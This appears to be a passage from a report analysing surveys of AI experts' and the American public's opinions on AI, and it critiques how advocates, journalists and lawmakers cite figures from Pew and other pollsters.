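In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed their June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers around the world. They found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey, a gap of 30 points. If we group Pew's results in the same way, the gap is similar, at 29 points, with 79% of experts and 50% of the public expecting AI's effect on the US to be positive or equally positive and negative.

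O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers and the public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists, compared with 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. That would explain how Pew's experts could share many of the public's worries and still expect a good outcome.

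The match with Pew is encouraging, but the two surveys have similar weaknesses. In the later paper, 81% of researchers were men and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Only about 5% of those invited finished the questionnaire. If enthusiasts are more willing to answer surveys about AI, both results will be too high.

Pew's expert figures also date from the autumn of 2024, and a single survey can't show whether experts have changed their minds since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that questioning the same experts repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of view from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one such panel. Its members have forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 twice, first in the summer of 2025, though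 repeating the survey doesn't correct for any bias in who agrees to join.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a newer comparison published in November, found much less optimism than Pew did. In it, 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. There was no area of life in which a majority of practitioners expected an overall benefit, whereas Pew's experts had been strongly positive about medical care and the economy. The gap between practitioners and the public was 23 points, compared with 39 between Pew's experts and the public, but in both surveys the specialists were about 3.3 times as likely as the public to be favourable.

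At least part of the difference between the two comparisons probably comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. The new survey's figures are lower than Pew's for the public as well as for people who work on AI, but Pew's own surveys show no comparable fall among the public. In February 2026, between 14% and 18% of each age group still expected AI to have a positive effect on society. People who work on AI may also have lost some confidence in it.

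## How are Pew's figures used in arguments about AI policy, and what do they support?

Pew takes no policy positions, but other people have used its figures to argue for legislation and to warn AI companies of a public backlash, sometimes drawing conclusions that Pew's questions don't support. Nobody appears to have counted how often lawmakers, agencies or companies cite Pew on AI, so the known examples don't show how common each use is.

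### Who cites Pew

On October 31, 2023, the day after President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, a Senate committee held a hearing on AI in the workplace. According to Medill on the Hill, a news site at Northwestern University's journalism school, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, opened the hearing by citing Pew for the claim that nearly six in ten workers had interacted with AI at work that year. He concluded that Congress needed to legislate, in cooperation with workers and business owners. But the statistic measures contact with AI, not whether workers wanted a law. It is also surprisingly high for a year in which only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so if it is right, it must include many other kinds of AI.

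In *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, the conservative group America's New Majority Project used Pew's August 2023 survey to argue that policies on privacy and other worries about AI "could draw bipartisan support". Its evidence was the 14-point rise in concern and the 53% of Americans who thought AI did more to hurt than help privacy. The group broke down concern by age and how much people had heard about AI, but gave no figures by party, so its evidence can't show that support would be bipartisan.

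The prediction may still be right, and another Pew survey from July 2023 supports it better. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 67% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots than that it would go too far. Majorities of both Democrats (75%) and Republicans (59%) gave that answer. Pew's Anderson (2024) presented these figures in *From Awareness to Regulation, What Americans Think about AI*, a June 2024 slide presentation to the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and made no recommendations. An advocate who quoted the result as "67% of Americans" would be wrong, because it excludes people who had not heard of ChatGPT, who were still a third of adults in February 2024.

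Pew's results reach a wider audience through the AI Index, a yearly review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). By September 2025, people had downloaded the 2025 edition 114,497 times, according to Stanford HAI. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies heavily on Pew's comparison of experts and the public in its public opinion chapter, and concludes that the two groups "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future" apart from harm to elections and personal relationships. That conclusion is too strong, because Pew also found the groups close together on two other questions about AI's future: whether the government would regulate too little and whether companies would use AI responsibly.

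The think tank Brookings based an episode of its technology policy podcast on the same comparison. Nicol Turner Lee, one of the podcast's two hosts, had advised Pew on the expert survey.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam said the results matter because lawmakers can see whether AI worries their constituents and companies can see how the public is receiving their products. She declined to predict a "techlash" and said it might come to nothing, but in his written introduction to the interview, Wiblin warned that one "might be more severe than industry anticipates". The results he discusses measure what people think of AI, not how many would boycott a product or protest against a data centre.

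Wiblin also raised two objections that he thought critics might make. One was that most people haven't thought about AI enough for their opinions to mean much. Yam replied that 95% of adults had heard at least a little about it and that Pew often offers a "not sure" answer. This defends many of Pew's questions well, but not the concern-excitement question, which has no "not sure" option.

The other objection was that people are always nervous about new technology. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, Pew found that 62% liked having so much information available, and Yam recalled little of the anxiety that surrounds AI today. She called the comparison "apples and oranges" because people chose to go online but often encounter AI without knowing it. The questions also differed. Liking access to information is closer to liking a chatbot's answers than to approving of AI's spread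 through daily life.

Pew's figures are probably cited so widely because the yearly series shows how opinion has changed as well as where it stands, and because anyone who doubts a result can look up the exact question wording. Pew's nonpartisan reputation also helps, since a conservative campaign group and a consumer federation can both cite it without seeming to rely on the other side.

### The 56% and the 10%

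One common comparison wrongly pairs answers to two different questions. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reported that only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and then that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years. It presented both figures as findings from the AI Index.

The 10% describes how people felt in June 2025, while the 56% is a forecast from autumn 2024. People who feel equally concerned and excited, as 38% of the public did in 2025, may well expect AI to do more good than harm, but they are not counted in the 10%.

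The two figures suggest a gap of 46 points. When Pew asked both groups the same questions in 2024, the gap was 39 points on AI's effect on the country and 36 on excitement. Comparing answers to different questions therefore exaggerates a gap that was already very large.

The AI Index itself doesn't make this mistake, because its opinion chapter compares experts' and the public's answers to the same questions. Stanford's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), isn't the source of the mistake either, because it takes its opinion figures from other surveys.

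### Can someone be concerned and still want AI?

Many Americans who are concerned about AI still accept some uses of it, so campaigners for strict rules are wrong when they treat concern as opposition, as they sometimes do. In Pew's June 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but 74% said it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Even if all the other adults accepted AI forecasting, they would make up only 50 of those 74 percentage points, so at least 24% of adults were both more concerned than excited and willing to have AI help forecast the weather. That is almost half of the concerned group, and the true share is probably higher.

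Majorities also accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for financial crimes (70%), detecting fraud in benefit claims (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). On more personal matters, majorities said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (73%) or in judging whether two people could fall in love (66%).

Pew also found that 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Wiblin wasn't sure whether they objected to officials using AI for help or only to AI having the final say. A ban on automated decisions would address only the second objection.

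Acceptance was also limited, with no more than about a third of Americans wanting AI to play a big role in any of the areas Pew listed. The Axios headline *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) was therefore a fair summary, and more accurate than saying that Americans reject AI.

The June 2026 survey on healthcare found a similar mix. Yam and colleagues report that 60% of adults would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. Yet 78% were open to AI translating for patients, including 52% who wanted a human to do a final review and 26% who would let AI work alone. About half or more would accept AI analysing and explaining scans and lab tests if a human checked the results. Insurance claims were the least popular use, with 46% wanting no AI and 5% willing to let AI decide alone.

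Pew titled its report *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*. CBS News covered the same survey under a nearly opposite headline, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026). Both headlines are accurate, because Pew's covers all eight tasks in the survey and CBS's covers two of the most sensitive.

These results give lawmakers more support for human review than for a ban. They are also consistent with a rule requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when AI is used. But people who want to be told may not want a law requiring it, and people might answer differently if review made care slower or more expensive.

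The averages also hide a large difference by income. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make health worse. Among lower-income adults, 25% expected an improvement and 41% expected worse health. The national figures were almost evenly split, at 37% to 36%. A hospital that relied on them when introducing AI could meet much more resistance in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one.

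### The race with China

Opponents of stricter rules often argue that slowing down would let China win. President Donald Trump has made this argument, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Pew's June 2026 survey gives the argument some support. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it highly important (54% to 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% to 26%). More adults thought China was ahead in AI than thought the US was (36% to 12%), and a third weren't sure.

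But people can consider American leadership in AI important without wanting AI development to speed up. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. If that was still true in June, at least 40% of adults both thought AI was moving too fast and considered American leadership at least somewhat important. Some of them may want the US to lead a slower race or to lead in safety, and others may not have noticed any conflict between the two views.

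Pew did not ask people to choose between leading in AI and slowing it down, so neither side can claim that its results show which one Americans prefer. An autumn 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is a better guide to priorities because it asked about several goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, according to Ortutay and Sanders. However, this poll didn't force a choice either, since respondents could rate every goal as important.

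### What people fear

Some advocates cite public concern to support their campaigns against a particular danger, such as AI escaping human control. Answers to the concern-excitement question don't show whether the public shares that fear, but Pew's June 2025 survey provides more relevant evidence. In it, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. Pew then asked people to explain the main reason for their rating in their own words.

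The first column of figures comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), except the job loss figure, which Wiblin gave in the 80,000 Hours interview. The second column multiplies each figure by 0.57 to convert it into a share of all adults.

| Main reason for seeing high risk | Of those who see high risk | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will erode human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
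| It will make accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% | 10% |
| People may not be able to control it | 17% | 10% |
| People will use it for crime or other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| It will take jobs | 9% | 5% |

Even the 10% who mentioned control did not all mean that machines might turn on people. As its example, Pew quoted a man in his sixties who feared society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is mainly a complaint about government. Yam said a "notable share" of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but gave no number.

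These shares are low partly because Pew asked only for the main reason. Someone who wrote about students becoming lazy may also fear unemployment and AI escaping human control. When pollsters ask about a specific danger, far more people say it worries them. Only about 5% of adults gave jobs as their main reason for seeing high risk, but in Pew's 2024 survey 56% were highly concerned about AI causing job losses. In September 2026, the pollster Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

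The Pew question closest to Quinnipiac's is from 2024 and is about "major harm to humans", which doesn't distinguish extinction from mass unemployment. Campaigners against catastrophic risk can fairly cite the Quinnipiac result as evidence that most Americans worry about it when asked. Respondents' written answers to Pew suggest that catastrophic risk isn't the first worry that comes to mind for most people.

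### How other polls compare

The AP-NORC poll and Pew's survey seven months earlier both found that a clear majority of adults thought AI was developing too fast and very few thought it too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew's figures were 63%, 19% and 2%, with another 16% "not sure", whereas the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was moving too quickly, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll, so the near-identical figures of 63% and 64% are partly a coincidence.

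The effect of a "not sure" option is even clearer in answers about regulation. Stanford's AI Index includes a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which covered all 50 states and asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. The last column includes only people who chose a side.

| Survey | Not far enough | Too far | Not sure | Not far enough, of those who chose |
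|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2023, on chatbots, among people who had heard of ChatGPT | 67% | 31% | No figure | 68% |
| Pew, August 2024 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| Civic Health and Institutions Project, 2025 | 41% | 27% | 33% | 60% |

In all three surveys, worry about too little regulation was much more common than worry about too much. Someone could use the first column alone to claim that demand for regulation fell by 26 points in two years, but the last column shows no such fall. The remaining differences could easily come from the wording and from whom each organisation surveyed.

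Poll results on trust in government also vary with the wording. In the spring of 2025, the polling firm Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries it surveyed. Pew's figure at about the same time was 44%, but Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than in its government, and the two organisations recruit respondents differently. A lobbyist could accurately cite whichever figure suited the argument.

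Different wording can change the size of a majority, or reduce it to less than half of respondents, without changing which side is larger. Our World in Data compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. A politician can therefore be much more confident about the direction of opinion than about any single percentage.

It is harder to tell how many votes depend on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. This suggests that neither party had yet turned public worry into support. AP-NORC's question about priorities compared goals within AI policy, such as protecting workers and competing with China, but did not compare AI with issues like the cost of living or immigration. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still choose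 a candidate for other reasons.
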